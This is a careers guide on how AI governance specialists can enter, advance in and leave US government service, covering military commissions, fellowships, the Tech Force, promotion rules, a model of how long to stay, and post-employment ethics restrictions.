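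The army decides where its officers serve. New officers rank the branches they would like, but someone who hoped for cyber operations may spend four years in the artillery. Officers change posts every two or three years, often moving to another part of the country. They learn planning and staff procedure in every post, but they learn how the Pentagon sets budgets or buys software only in posts that deal with these, and many don't get such a post until their thirties.

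A direct commission makes a qualified civilian an officer in a particular specialism, which avoids much of this gamble. The U.S. Army's *Direct Commission Program* lists openings on active duty and in the reserves. One full-time post, for a captain, requires a degree in data science or a related subject and five years' work with large datasets. Another, for officers who build cyber tools, is open to part-time applicants with at least five years as software developers, and the army prefers those who have studied AI. The programme does not teach people their specialism, so it is of little use to a recent politics graduate.

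### Reserve service and Detachment 201

Reservists keep their civilian jobs and usually train one weekend a month and about two weeks a year. Federal law requires employers to give them leave and take them back afterwards. Officers can maintain contacts in defence through a part-time commission, but those in units far from Washington will learn little about national policy. The army can also call its reservists to full-time duty, possibly abroad, at a bad time for their civilian careers.

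The army has made direct commissions much faster, though its statements differ on how long they take. Lincoln (2026), in *Army modernizes Direct Commissioning Program to accelerate access to critical talent*, says the process now takes less than six months, down from years. The army's application page still gives a figure of up to a year. It is safer to plan for a year, because the new system is recent and Lincoln is an army officer describing his own service's reform. The programme used to commission about 50 people a year, and a single selection board in May and June 2026 considered 60 candidates in fields including AI. Successful candidates attend a six-week course and then train for their branch. Task & Purpose's *The Army hopes to lure civilian tech workers* reports that most technical recruits enter as lieutenants or captains. In a similar scheme for cyber specialists, Air Force Reserve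 Command requires four years of part-time duty followed by four in the inactive reserve.

The best-known army reservists joined through Detachment 201, which the army formed in June 2025 to commission technology executives as lieutenant colonels, a rank that career officers usually reach after about 16 years. The first four were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil, then of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief. According to Computer Weekly, Brynt Parmeter, the Pentagon's first chief talent officer, had the idea after meeting Sankar at a conference in 2024. He wanted executives to be able to serve at once without giving up their jobs.

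The army set up the unit before deciding what the unit would do. Defense One's *‘Innovation Corps’ tech execs are in training, but don’t have assignments yet* (2025) described a four-week course followed by one weekend a month, and quoted an army official who could not say which projects the four executives would work on. In DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), the army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, says that the executives have since helped place software developers in operational units, looked for ways to speed up munitions production, and applied ideas from self-driving cars to robots in the air and at sea. Nobody outside the army has assessed how much difference this work made.

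Most criticism concerns conflicts of interest. Palantir and OpenAI sell to the Defense Department, and OpenAI announced a $200 million defence contract within days of Weil's commissioning. Defence officials, analysts and congressional aides told Military.com that they liked the idea of bringing in technical talent but worried about officers with a financial stake in army suppliers. At first the army said only that the four would make no buying decisions and that its lawyers would work out what counted as a conflict. When it commissioned three more executives in June 2026, a spokesman told DefenseScoop that members must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests. Members also file financial disclosures, lawyers review each task, and the law bars them from choosing suppliers.

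These rules prevent the most obvious abuse, an officer steering a contract to his own company, but they are weaker against advice given long before a contract exists. An executive who persuades the army to use more autonomous vehicles helps every company that makes them or writes their software, and the lawyer reviewing the task may not notice the link to the executive's own investments. The disclosures are confidential, so outsiders cannot check for such links. Miller says Sankar may not deal with any AI programme and has instead helped with managing talent, so strict recusal also deprives the army of much of the expertise for which it wanted him.

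Few readers will face this choice, because Detachment 201 is closed to applications and requires at least ten years in industry and a top leadership role at a company. For ordinary staff at an AI company, the lesson is to get a written ruling on conflicts of interest before accepting any reserve post that deals with the company's customers.

### Fellowships, loans and the Tech Force

The Horizon Fellowship pays specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies to work in the executive branch, a congressional office or a think tank. Fellows need no policy experience. They choose which offices to approach, and the programme helps with introductions and interviews. Applications for the 2027 group closed on 30 August 2026, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) adds that the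 institute planned to make most offers by the end of November and fellows typically start the following summer.

Horizon fellows learn different things depending on their host. A placement with a Senate committee gives practice with amendments, while one in a think tank gives time to write but little direct experience of government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* lists the junior track, for recent graduates, as part of the think tank track. The fellowships are also temporary, and many fellows will have to leave just as colleagues begin to trust them with important work. Some critics object to private donors paying people who advise Congress, and a few offices may be wary of taking fellows for that reason.

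TechCongress places people with technical backgrounds in congressional offices for about a year. Emmy Ly, a security engineer who interned there in 2025, says on the TechCongress website that engineers should commit to a narrow policy area and start writing before they feel ready. An engineer who arrives with three short papers on model security, for example, gives an office a reason to assign her that subject.

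The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets a federal agency borrow someone from a university, a state or local government, a federally funded research centre or an approved non-profit. The agency, the lender and the employee sign an agreement that sets the duties and says how much of the salary each organisation will pay, and either may pay all of it. A loan can last two years, and the agency can extend it for two more. The employee must normally have worked for the lender for at least 90 days, follows federal ethics rules while on loan, and usually keeps their old pay and benefits. The arrangement suits a professor or a RAND researcher. AI companies do not qualify as lenders, so their employees need another route. An employee also needs a willing employer and an agency official who wants them specifically, so the Act is a poor way for someone without contacts to enter government.

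The US Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025, recruits mostly early-career technologists for one- or two-year terms. It requires no degree or minimum experience (Fortune, 2025). OPM tests applicants and sends shared lists of approved candidates to agencies, which choose, hire and pay them. Agencies may skip the usual ranking of applicants, but clearances still add months. The Pentagon has its own branch of the programme (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*).

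The Tech Force has grown more slowly than OPM planned. The first application round closed on 2 February 2026. By May the programme had hired about 200 people, but only about ten had started work, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*. By November about 500 were at work, half the goal for the first group (FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026)). An applicant is therefore safer keeping their current job until the agency confirms a start date.

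The work itself is a bigger problem for someone aiming at AI governance. OPM's *Making Government Cool Again* promises that engineers will work directly with the most senior agency leaders. But the listed projects mainly involve deploying AI, building applications and replacing old data systems, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that testing frontier models is not among them. An engineer who spends two years repairing a housing database will learn how government buys and runs software, which helps with questions about public-sector AI but teaches little about regulating a frontier developer.

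The programme does provide a way back to industry. Its partners include OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which offer training and have committed to consider former members for jobs, though not to hire them. Those who want to stay in government may have to compete for a post like anyone else, unless the White House adopts the institute's proposal to give them easier entry for up to three years.

### What fellows do afterwards

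Horizon has released more figures than most programmes, and they are encouraging. In a job advertisement, the Horizon Institute for Public Service says that more than 80 fellows have taken full-time placements since 2022, that it is placing 35 more in 2026, and that a large majority of former fellows stay in policy and public service. An earlier assessment, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, put the share who stayed at 100%, when Horizon had placed just over 50 people. The two figures are compatible, since a programme is less likely to retain everyone as it grows.

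Both figures come from organisations with an interest in the result. Horizon is describing itself, and Founders Pledge, which advises donors, was recommending that they fund Horizon after interviewing several fellows and people working in policy. Neither organisation says how many fellows had finished or what jobs they took. "Policy and public service" is broad enough to include think tanks, so the share who remained in government could be much lower. Founders Pledge judged it too early to be confident about the effect on careers.

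Even a complete list of fellows' jobs would not show what the fellowship caused, because Horizon selects able people who already want to work in policy, and some would have done so without it. A better test would compare fellows with finalists who narrowly missed a place, counting how many in each group worked on AI policy after five years and recording how senior they were. Horizon presumably has the names needed for this comparison.

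Whether fellows find a placement depends heavily on who pays them. Under the Presidential Management Fellows programme, a federal scheme for people with advanced degrees that the government closed in 2025, agencies had to pay the fellow's salary and an extra $8,000 to the Office of Personnel Management. In the programme's last ten years, an average of half of its finalists did not get a federal post, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Horizon reports that it matches nearly all its fellows with hosts, but it covers their salaries, so its high placement rate is weaker evidence of demand than it looks. A fellow who wants to stay should find out early whether the host could afford to employ them. The Tech Force follows the older programme's model more closely, and few of its members will finish before 2028.

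### Citizenship and the British routes

Most civilian jobs in US agencies are open only to citizens, with narrow exceptions. The rules are stricter for intelligence agencies and officer commissions. Congress is somewhat more open, since it can employ permanent residents who are seeking citizenship. Fellows must still meet the rules of the institution that hosts them.

Rules for dual citizens vary by employer. DCSA's *FAQs* says they may apply for jobs at the agency but must resolve any concern about foreign loyalty before they get a clearance. The army's direct commission programme does not accept them. Dual citizens should ask about the particular post before giving up a passport they may want later.

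In the United Kingdom, the usual graduate route is the Fast Stream, a civil service programme that moves recruits between departments over several years. Recruits typically apply in the autumn and start about a year later. They learn how ministers and departments work, but have limited control over their postings and may not work on AI. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, hires researchers and policy staff directly and has offered technical specialists far more than ordinary civil service pay. Many civil service posts are open to Irish citizens and to Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in the UK, though some are reserved for UK nationals. An Indian or Canadian researcher who could not join CAISI may therefore be able to get a post in London, subject to vetting, which has residence requirements.

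### Three people choosing a route

A 22-year-old American with a politics degree, almost no savings and a general interest in AI should probably apply to congressional offices first. The new Congress begins in January 2027, and newly elected members have whole offices to fill. She could start within weeks, see a full year of legislation and move to a better post when one opens. Gordon recommends telling people exactly which job one wants and relying more on individual conversations than on large events. He adds that a good letter to a constituent will help a congressional application more than a ten-page research paper will, and that interns should try each routine task at least once so that they can list them.

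If she cannot live in Washington on about $50,000, an agency post or Horizon's junior track would suit her better because both pay more. An agency would also be better if she is unwilling to work for a party. A strong interest in China's military programmes, perhaps with good Mandarin, would favour an intelligence agency. She could apply there at the same time, since the answer may take a year, and publish something while she waits.

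A 30-year-old machine-learning engineer needs a general apprenticeship less, because employers already want her technical knowledge. She lacks experience of how officials use that knowledge, which she could gain in a year or two at a congressional office or an agency that handles AI. But she has missed Horizon's latest deadline, and if the next round follows a similar timetable, she would start in mid-2028. She should apply to the Tech Force now, and accept an offer only if the agency names a post in testing, securing or buying AI systems. Otherwise she would do better to keep her job, write on one narrow subject and apply to Horizon and TechCongress in the next round.

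Money might change her decision. If she earns $350,000 and takes a $150,000 post for two years, she gives up $400,000 before tax. Unvested shares could matter even more. Managers who join the Tech Force on unpaid leave from partner companies may keep theirs, FedScoop reports, but other recruits need to check with both their employer and the agency's ethics office. A direct offer from CAISI would be better than any of these programmes if CAISI could show that the post's funding was secure. If she held only a work visa, a think tank would be the realistic choice. If she mainly wants to help the armed forces without leaving her company, she could apply for a part-time commission. The deadline for the army's May board is 22 March 2027.

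The third person is a 38-year-old army officer with 16 years' service, a current TS/SCI clearance and recent experience in cyber operations. More government service would mostly repeat experience he already has. He meets the main requirements of both OpenAI's product policy post and Anthropic's more senior post, so he should apply to companies and think tanks before he leaves the army, while his clearance is active and his contacts are recent. If his commander agrees, the SkillBridge programme may let him spend his last weeks or months of service working for a civilian employer on military pay. Joining the reserves would help keep his clearance in use.

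An officer who had spent those 16 years in the infantry would need a different plan, because he would have leadership experience and standing but little knowledge of AI. A year with a congressional defence committee or as a Horizon senior fellow would give him a subject to specialise in and show him how Congress works. The preference for veterans in federal hiring might also help him. FedScoop reports that an official at another agency complained publicly that this preference made Tech Force recruitment difficult.

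For either officer, the most important fact may be the pension. Under the older system, which covers many officers who joined before 2018, an officer who serves 20 years receives half his average basic pay from his three highest-paid years. If that average were $120,000, he would receive $60,000 a year from the age of 42. He would forfeit this by leaving at 38, although he could complete the 20 years in the reserves and draw a smaller pension, normally from 60. An officer who expects the decisive years of AI policy to come before 2030 may still prefer to leave now, but he should first calculate how much he would lose.

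## Slow promotion and how long to stay

Unlike an army officer four years short of a pension, civil servants seldom have a clear date to plan around. It is easy for them to stay because the next promotion always seems a year away. The actual wait depends on the federal grade scale, whose best-known rule changed in October 2026.

### Grades and the one-year rule

Each grade of the General Schedule has ten pay steps. A graduate entering policy work typically starts at GS-7, or at GS-9 with a master's degree. Policy staff then rise two grades at a time up to GS-11, and one at a time after that. A GS-13 is usually a specialist who works without close supervision, and a GS-15 often runs a small office or advises its head. The government's top managers, who form the Senior Executive Service, and the more senior political appointees rank above GS-15.

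Until recently, an employee also had to spend at least 52 weeks at one grade before promotion to the next. This time-in-grade rule, section 300.604 of the federal personnel regulations, covered most competitive posts at GS-6 and above. Congress introduced the limit in 1950, during the Korean War, because the number of high-grade posts had risen sharply in the Second World War. The law lapsed in 1978, but the regulation stayed in force. OPM's *Elimination of Time in Grade* (2026), the proposal to abolish the rule, describes earlier attempts in 1995, 1996 and 2008. The 2008 attempt produced a final rule, but the next administration withdrew it before it took effect.

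OPM abolished the requirement in a final rule published on 19 October 2026. RedState's *Federal Personnel Office Shocks the System* (2026), an approving article on a conservative site, quotes the text, which still requires employees to meet the qualification standard for the higher post. Final rules usually take effect at least 30 days after publication. Agencies may keep their own waiting periods, so an employee hoping for an early promotion should ask the personnel office about its policy.

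The change is smaller than it sounds, because the qualification standards would often delay promotion anyway. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, argued for the change with the example of a young employee who masters her job in six months but cannot move up because she hasn't "sat in your chair long enough". FERC's *Administrative and Management Positions*, the federal energy regulator's copy of OPM's standard, allows a master's degree or doctorate to replace experience for GS-9 and GS-11, but requires every candidate for GS-12 and above to have a year of specialised experience equivalent to the next lower grade. A new GS-11 analyst with no relevant earlier work therefore still needs a year before she qualifies for GS-12.

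Employees hired below their level gain the most. A new employee with a relevant doctorate who accepted a GS-9 post could qualify for GS-11 almost at once. An engineer with six years' experience who joined at GS-12 could compete for a GS-14 post within months if some of that earlier work was equivalent to GS-13. Agencies also have a little more room for exceptions. According to OPM's *General Schedule Qualification Policies* (2022), they can modify the standards for some moves by existing staff whose background suggests they would succeed.

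Managers cannot always promote the people they want to. In a post with a career ladder, such as GS-9 to GS-12, the agency can promote an employee up to the top grade of the ladder without a new competition. After that, the employee must normally compete for a vacancy. The Partnership for Public Service's *comments on Office of Personnel Management Elimination of Time in Grade* (2026) supported abolishing the time-in-grade rule but warned that removing a rule does not change how agencies behave. The Partnership, a non-profit that works to improve the civil service, asked for independent audits or higher-level reviews to prevent favouritism. It also pointed out that OPM's wish for managers to promote on performance conflicts with its wish for most employees to receive a middling rating. Newhouse (2026), in *$25,000 bonuses for top-performing feds*, reports that OPM has capped the share of civil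 servants who can earn the top two ratings in fiscal 2026. Managers may find it hard to justify an early promotion for someone whose rating is the same as most colleagues'.

The best evidence on what happens without time-in-grade comes from a trial at China Lake, a navy research site in California, which replaced grades with broad pay bands. OPM reports that workers there moved up more slowly than those on the General Schedule, at least at first. OPM uses this finding to reassure people who fear a rush of promotions, but it also gives ambitious applicants a reason not to expect rapid promotion. Because China Lake changed its whole pay system, its results may not carry over to ordinary offices.

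### The fastest case and the usual one

An analyst who enters at GS-9 with a master's degree and no relevant experience, and who wins promotion every 52 weeks, would reach GS-11 after one year, GS-12 after two, GS-13 after three, GS-14 after four and GS-15 after five. The table compares this with a more usual career. The usual times are rough estimates and vary widely between agencies. Pay is the rounded 2026 salary at the first step of each grade in Washington.

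| Grade | Fastest, years from entry | Usual, years from entry | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-9 | 0 | 0 | $71,000 |
| GS-11 | 1 | 1 | $85,000 |
| GS-12 | 2 | 2 to 3 | $102,000 |
| GS-13 | 3 | 4 to 6 | $122,000 |
| GS-14 | 4 | 7 to 11 | $144,000 |
| GS-15 | 5 | 12 or more, and many never do | $169,000 |

The two columns diverge from GS-13 because most career ladders end at about that grade. After that, promotion depends on someone leaving or a new post being funded, and a shrinking office offers few of either. Hardly anyone gets four or five promotions in a row on schedule, so the fastest case is best treated as a limit on how quickly an analyst can advance. That limit applied under the old rule and still applies to someone with no outside experience.

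Employees who stay at one grade still get rises as they move up its steps, yearly at first and then every two or three years. A GS-14 at step 5 in Washington earns $163,104. The law caps General Schedule pay at the rate for a fairly senior class of political appointee, which is about $197,000 in 2026. A GS-15 in Washington reaches the cap at step 6, normally after seven years in the grade, so the last four steps add nothing to their pay.

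By rough estimate, a think tank might pay a research assistant $55,000 to $75,000 and an established researcher $90,000 to $150,000, so someone heading for a think tank gives up little or no money by serving in government first. AI companies pay much more. The OpenAI product policy post described earlier pays $280,000 plus equity and asks for at least four years' experience. After four years our analyst would earn $144,000 on the fastest path and perhaps $122,000 on the usual one, so each further year in government could cost her around $140,000 to $160,000 before tax, excluding equity.

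### Ways round the ladder

The simplest way to avoid the lower grades is to enter above them. An agency can hire an outsider into a GS-13 or GS-14 post if she has a year of experience equivalent to the grade below. Even under the old rule, an existing employee did not need the 52 weeks if she applied through a competition open to the public.

Another way to avoid slow promotion is to take a post in the excepted service, which agencies fill outside the normal competitive rules. Intelligence agencies and the Tech Force hire this way. After the 1950 law lapsed in 1978, time-in-grade rules applied to moves within the excepted service only if an agency chose to impose them. Political appointees can bypass the promotion system completely, so a president can place a 32-year-old in a job that a career official would take 20 years to reach.

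Some employees leave and return at a higher grade. For example, suppose a GS-12 moves to a think tank after three years and spends three more leading research on chip controls. If that work is equivalent to a GS-13's, she can then apply for a GS-14 vacancy, when many of her former colleagues will be at GS-13. Former career employees can often return through reinstatement, without competing against the public, but usually only to a grade they have already held. They must compete for a higher one. They also need a suitable vacancy at the right time, and a hiring freeze in 2025 closed most vacancies for months.

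Agencies have more ways to raise an employee's pay than to raise their rank. Critical position pay allows much higher salaries for a few posts that an agency could not otherwise fill. Sandiford (2026), in *400 federal positions will now earn salaries of $400,000*, reports that President Trump ordered its use for up to 400 national security roles. In August, OPM issued a final rule that removed several limits on this pay but confirmed that an agency can cut or end it and that the employee has no right to appeal. Few newcomers will be candidates, but for an experienced AI engineer, an offer like this would remove most of the financial argument for leaving, at least for as long as the agency kept paying it.

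The armed forces have fewer exceptions. An army officer normally becomes a first lieutenant after about 18 months, a captain after four years and a major after about ten. Officers passed over twice for promotion usually have to leave, so they cannot stay at a comfortable rank as a GS-13 employee can.

British civil servants have no time-in-grade requirement and are usually promoted by applying for a post at the next grade. A graduate on the Fast Stream might reach Grade 7, where people often lead a small policy team, within three to five years. But pay rises within a grade are small, so ambitious officials change jobs every year or two, and departments lose people just as they have learned the subject.

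### For and against slow promotion

Britain's experience is a good argument for slow promotion. Officials need time to see the consequences of their decisions. The United States issued its main chip controls in October 2022 and closed the most important loophole a year later. Someone who helped set the first limits and then moved to another subject in early 2023 would not have had to deal with Nvidia's redesigned chips. An official who changes posts every year also never follows a federal budget from start to finish.

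Slow promotion also helps an office retain institutional knowledge when appointees change, and gives people in other departments time to learn whose word they can trust. A fixed waiting period is crude but hard to manipulate, because it applies equally to the director's friend and to the analyst who told the director he was wrong. The Partnership's worry about favouritism is more warranted now that OPM has removed the waiting period and made some career officials easier to fire.

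Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026) describes that second change. A February 2026 rule created a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, for an estimated 50,000 posts that influence policy. People in these posts lose the right to appeal to the independent Merit Systems Protection Board if their agency dismisses them. The president decides which posts to include. Job security used to partly compensate for slow promotion, and the posts most likely to lose it are those that someone interested in AI governance would want.

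The main argument against slow promotion is that it keeps people below the level where officials make decisions for years. Even an analyst who reaches GS-15 in five years is still below the assistant secretaries who settle most interagency disputes. On the usual path, she would spend a decade preparing papers for other people's meetings. A junior expert can have real influence through such papers, but only if someone senior reads them and agrees. The designers of the 2022 chip controls did not rise through slow promotion, and several entered the administration near the top.

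The work a person does at each grade may matter more than how long they spend there. In *OPM is ending a promotion rule* (Tarquinii, 2026), a former federal personnel chief argues that managers should look more closely at who gets the assignments that prepare people for promotion. An analyst who spends three years as an office's only expert on AI testing could learn more than one who earns three promotions for managing correspondence. For someone who plans to leave, slow promotion is a serious drawback only if the interesting work is reserved for higher grades.

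### A calculation of how long to stay

The value of another year in government depends on how many useful years remain afterwards. The simple calculation below illustrates this with invented numbers.

Let one unit be the good a person does in a year of AI governance work outside government, without having served. After s years of service, the same person produces 1 + (1 − e^(−s/1.5)) units a year outside government. The bracketed part, the gain from service, starts at zero and approaches 1, so service can at most double what someone achieves in a year. The gain grows quickly at first, reaching 63% of its maximum after 18 months, 86% after three years and 96% after five. While in service, the person produces only 0.4 units a year, because a junior official has little influence.

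If the horizon is T years, meaning that the work stops mattering after that, the total is:

0.4s + (T − s) × (2 − e^(−s/1.5))

The first term is the work done in government, and the second is the work done afterwards. For a five-year horizon and a stay of 1.2 years, the yearly output afterwards is 2 − e^(−0.8), or about 1.55. The service produces 0.5 units and the remaining 3.8 years produce 5.9, for a total of 6.4, compared with 5.0 without service.

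The best stay is the length at which a little more service adds as much to the later years as it takes away from them. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^(−s/1.5) × (1 + (T − s)/1.5) = 1.6, which a spreadsheet can solve for s. The last column of the table assumes that the person loses nine months waiting to start, for example for a clearance, and then chooses the best stay for the time left.

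| Horizon | Best stay | Total without service | Total with service | Total with service after nine wasted months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.7 years | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 years | 1.2 years | 5.0 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| 10 years | 2.1 years | 10.0 | 14.7 | 13.4 |
| 20 years | 3.1 years | 20.0 | 32.9 | 31.5 |

The best length of stay grows much more slowly than the number of useful years someone has ahead, because most of the learning comes early. For someone with 20 useful years ahead, the best stay is about three years. The wait matters a lot when someone has few useful years ahead. With three years, it turns service from a modest gain into a clear loss, and with five, service is barely worthwhile. The break-even point is about four and a half years.

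A person can avoid most of that damage by continuing to do useful AI governance work during the nine months. This adds 0.75 units, which brings the totals to 3.2 for a three-year horizon and 6.0 for five years, both better than not serving. An applicant who resigns first and waits at home doesn't gain the 0.75 units.

A long minimum commitment has a similar effect. Four years as an army officer would yield 3.5 units over a five-year horizon, compared with 5.0 from not serving. Over ten years it would yield 13.2, close to the best possible 14.7. People with long horizons therefore lose little by staying a year or two too long, but people with short ones should avoid any post they cannot leave.

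The most doubtful assumption is that service can double a person's output. People outside government learn too, but the calculation holds their yield at 1 for the whole period. If service adds at most half a unit a year, the best stays fall to 0.3, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.6 years. If the person also wastes nine months, service now produces less than staying out over five years (4.5 units against 5.0) and only slightly more over ten (10.8 against 10.0). Someone who already works at a good think tank, with colleagues who know Washington well, is probably closer to this version than to the first.

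The calculation also assumes that people learn at a steady rate, but in practice learning is uneven. An aide who leaves Congress in October misses the final negotiations over the defence bill, which may be the most instructive part of the year. The calculation also leaves out money. Finally, it assumes that the gains last, but clearances lapse and contacts change jobs, which is a reason to go straight from government into the job one was preparing for.

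The calculation's most serious omission by far is the possibility that a government post matters more than the later job. The figure of 0.4 suits a junior analyst on routine work but is far too low for someone drafting an important rule. On the original numbers, a hypothetical official who joined the White House team on chip controls in January 2021 with a five-year horizon should have left in the spring of 2022, more than six months before the rule came out. If her work there was worth 1.5 units a year, the best stay rises from 1.2 years to 2.5, and she would still have been there when it was issued. At 2 units or more she should never leave, because no later job in this calculation can do better. Anyone who uses such numbers should first estimate the value of the actual post, and estimate it again whenever the work changes.

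### Horizons and AI forecasts

The right horizon depends partly on how soon AI will transform the economy and the balance of power between states, and forecasts differ by decades. Some people at the leading AI companies expect AI to do most AI research before 2030, which would suggest a horizon of three years or less for someone deciding at the end of 2026. Many academic researchers and professional forecasters don't expect AI to match people at nearly all work until around the middle of the century, which would suggest a horizon of 20 years or more.

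Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. It gave an even chance of fully automating every occupation, which sounds like almost the same achievement, only by 2116. The survey is three years old and AI has advanced quickly since, so both dates may well be too late. The survey is still a good reason not to treat any single year as the end of one's useful career.

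Governance work may also stop mattering earlier or later than a forecast of AI progress suggests. Governments may settle the main rules before the most capable systems arrive, or may need experienced people most in the years afterwards. For a horizon of three to five years, the calculation gives a best stay of about a year, which is consistent with 80,000 Hours' advice to move to AI work sooner if the key decisions are close.

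People who are unsure of the horizon can use an average, because for any given stay, each extra year of horizon adds the same amount to the total. Someone who thinks that 5 and 20 years are equally likely can plan for 12.5 years and serve for about 2.4. If the horizon turns out to be five years, that stay still yields 5.6 units, more than not serving, provided she did not lose months waiting to start. She can also change her mind after a year in most civilian posts. But if each year before the decisive period matters more than each year after it, she should give the shorter horizon more weight and leave earlier.

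### Dean Ball's four months

Dean Ball's stay at the White House was far shorter than any in the table. Ball had been a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, and had written a widely read newsletter on AI policy. In April 2025 he joined the Office of Science and Technology Policy as a senior adviser. He was the main staff drafter of *America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, which recommended more than 90 federal actions. He left in August for the Foundation for American Innovation and went back to writing.

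Under the formula, four months of service would add only 20% to the value of a person's later work, and the service itself would count for 0.13 units. That badly understates the value of a job in which one person writes much of the government's main plan for AI. Ball's stay was valuable mostly for the work he did there. He may also have gained contacts and standing, but he already had plenty of both, so it is hard to tell how much four months added.

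The timing also helped. In January 2025 President Trump had ordered officials to produce the plan within 180 days, so Ball arrived when there was a document to write and a deadline to meet. He already had worked-out views on most of the subject, and as an adviser brought in from outside he did not have to climb the grade scale. He could also leave once the plan was out without abandoning an unfinished project, though others then had to carry out its recommendations.

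A 23-year-old could not follow Ball's example. Getting an ordinary federal job would take her almost as long as the four months she spent in it, and in that time she would learn little more than her office's routine. The example is more useful to established experts who are unwilling to give up several years. They might turn down a general advisory post and wait for a specific task, such as a strategy with a deadline or a rule that an agency must rewrite. But many officials shape the wording of a plan, and nobody can know how different the one Ball worked on would have been without him.

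### Signs that it is time to leave or to stay

Repetition is probably the most reliable sign that someone is learning less from a job. An analyst who spends her second autumn writing the same budget papers for the same people, and can predict every comment, has learned most of what that post can teach. She might first ask for a different assignment. A temporary posting to another office is often easier to get than a promotion, because under OPM's policies she would not have to meet most of the post's qualification requirements.

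The next grade is worth waiting for only if it brings different work. Before staying another year for a promotion, an employee should find out whether the post exists, whether it is funded and what its last holder did. A promised GS-14 means little if the agency has no vacancy. An aide with a powerful boss should also consider when that boss might leave office, since research on lobbyists suggests that the connection loses much of its value as soon as that happens.

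Some service milestones are worth a short delay in leaving. Three years of federal service normally brings career status, which lets a former employee seek reinstatement at any time, while someone who leaves earlier usually keeps that right for only three years. An employee at two years and ten months would be foolish to leave over a minor annoyance. Five years brings a right to a small pension later, but five years is a long time in AI policy, and a small pension is a weak reason to spend two more years on work that no longer matters.

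The strongest reason to stay is that the employee can affect an important decision that will be made soon. If her office will settle the rules for testing frontier models within six months and is discussing her draft, she should probably decline a company's offer or ask the company to wait. The case for staying is much weaker if the decision has been repeatedly postponed for two years. It is weaker still if the White House has taken over the subject from her office, as happened to several teams working on chips and AI in 2025. She could then move to the office that now handles the subject, if it has a vacancy, or take what she knows to an employer outside government.

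## Legal limits on what former officials may do

Former US officials may work for almost any employer, but section 207 of the federal criminal code, the main law covering them, limits what they may do in the new job. The regulations under it, reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, let people of every rank join any private or public organisation. The earliest limits apply while officials are still in government, as soon as they start looking for other work.

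### Job talks while still in office

Section 208 of the same code makes it a crime for an executive branch official to work on a matter that would affect the finances of an organisation with which she is negotiating for a job. She must recuse herself, which means staying out of the matter completely. Ethics regulations extend this duty to officials who have only sent the organisation a CV.

How soon an official looking for another job must step aside from a matter depends on the kind of work. In one example that CustomsMobile reprints, a safety inspector who has sent unsolicited CVs to several textile companies may not take part in inspecting one of them. An official working on a general policy that affects many banks may write to one of them offering her services, and may keep working on the policy until the bank shows interest in discussing the offer. A bare acknowledgement of her letter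 doesn't count as interest. The duty to step aside ends when either side turns the other down, or normally after two months without a reply to an unsolicited approach.

The STOCK Act of 2012 also requires officials who file public financial disclosures, mainly political appointees and people ranked above GS-15, to notify their ethics office in writing within three business days of starting to negotiate for a job. A GS-14 analyst doesn't normally file such disclosures, but she must still recuse herself, and should tell whoever assigns her work. If her office deals with only five or six AI companies and she applies to three of them, she may have little work left to do, so she would be wise to finish her most important project before applying.

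Federal regulations advise employees to consult an agency ethics official about the limits that will apply after they leave, but these conversations are not confidential. The Department of Commerce's *Non-Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026) warns that its ethics officials represent the government and that attorney-client privilege does not protect what employees tell them. Anyone who thinks she may already have broken a rule is better off speaking to her own lawyer first.

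### Bans on contacting the government

Section 207 restricts former officials' attempts to influence the government on someone else's behalf. The table summarises its main bans, as set out in the department's guide and a companion guide, the Department of Commerce's *Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026).

| Former official | May not try to influence | Subject | Duration |
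|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who took a personal and substantial part in a matter | Any federal agency or court | That matter, if it involves specific parties | As long as the matter lasts |
| Anyone who was responsible for a matter in their last year, even if a subordinate did the work | Any federal agency or court | That matter, if it involves specific parties | Two years |
| Senior officials, with base pay of at least $197,220 in 2026 | Their former agency | Anything on which they want official action | One year |

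The bans that last two years or for the life of a matter cover only a "particular matter involving specific parties", such as a contract, a licence application, an investigation or a lawsuit. They do not cover a rule of general application, which applies to everyone who meets its terms. CustomsMobile's *Permanent restriction on any former employee's representations to United States* reprints an example in which a Food and Drug Administration employee drafted a rule for makers of a certain medical device. Only three or four companies made or were developing the device, but others could enter the market. The employee could therefore leave and represent one of those companies in connection with the rule. But if she had helped defend the rule against a lawsuit, she could not have represented anyone in that suit.

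Whether an official took a "substantial" part in a matter depends on how much her work mattered to the outcome. Approving one critical step may be enough, while weeks spent checking a contract's budget may not be. According to the Agriculture Department's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Post-Employment Restrictions* (2026), a former official should ask whether she will be trying to influence a federal employee, and whether the subject is a matter with specific parties that she worked on or was responsible for. If either answer is no, neither of these two bans applies.

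The one-year ban for senior officials covers far more subjects. For example, a senior career official who left the Agriculture Department two months ago may not invite the secretary to speak at a conference on behalf of her new employer. But the ban usually applies only to an official's former agency, and the Commerce Department treats the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and NIST as separate agencies. A senior official at CAISI, which is part of NIST, could therefore lobby BIS the day after leaving, but Senate-confirmed appointees may not lobby any part of the Commerce Department.

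Few readers starting a government career will reach the senior threshold. Only base pay counts toward it, not the Washington supplement, so even a GS-15 at the top step is well below it. An AI specialist hired on critical position pay would probably exceed it, even without managing anyone.

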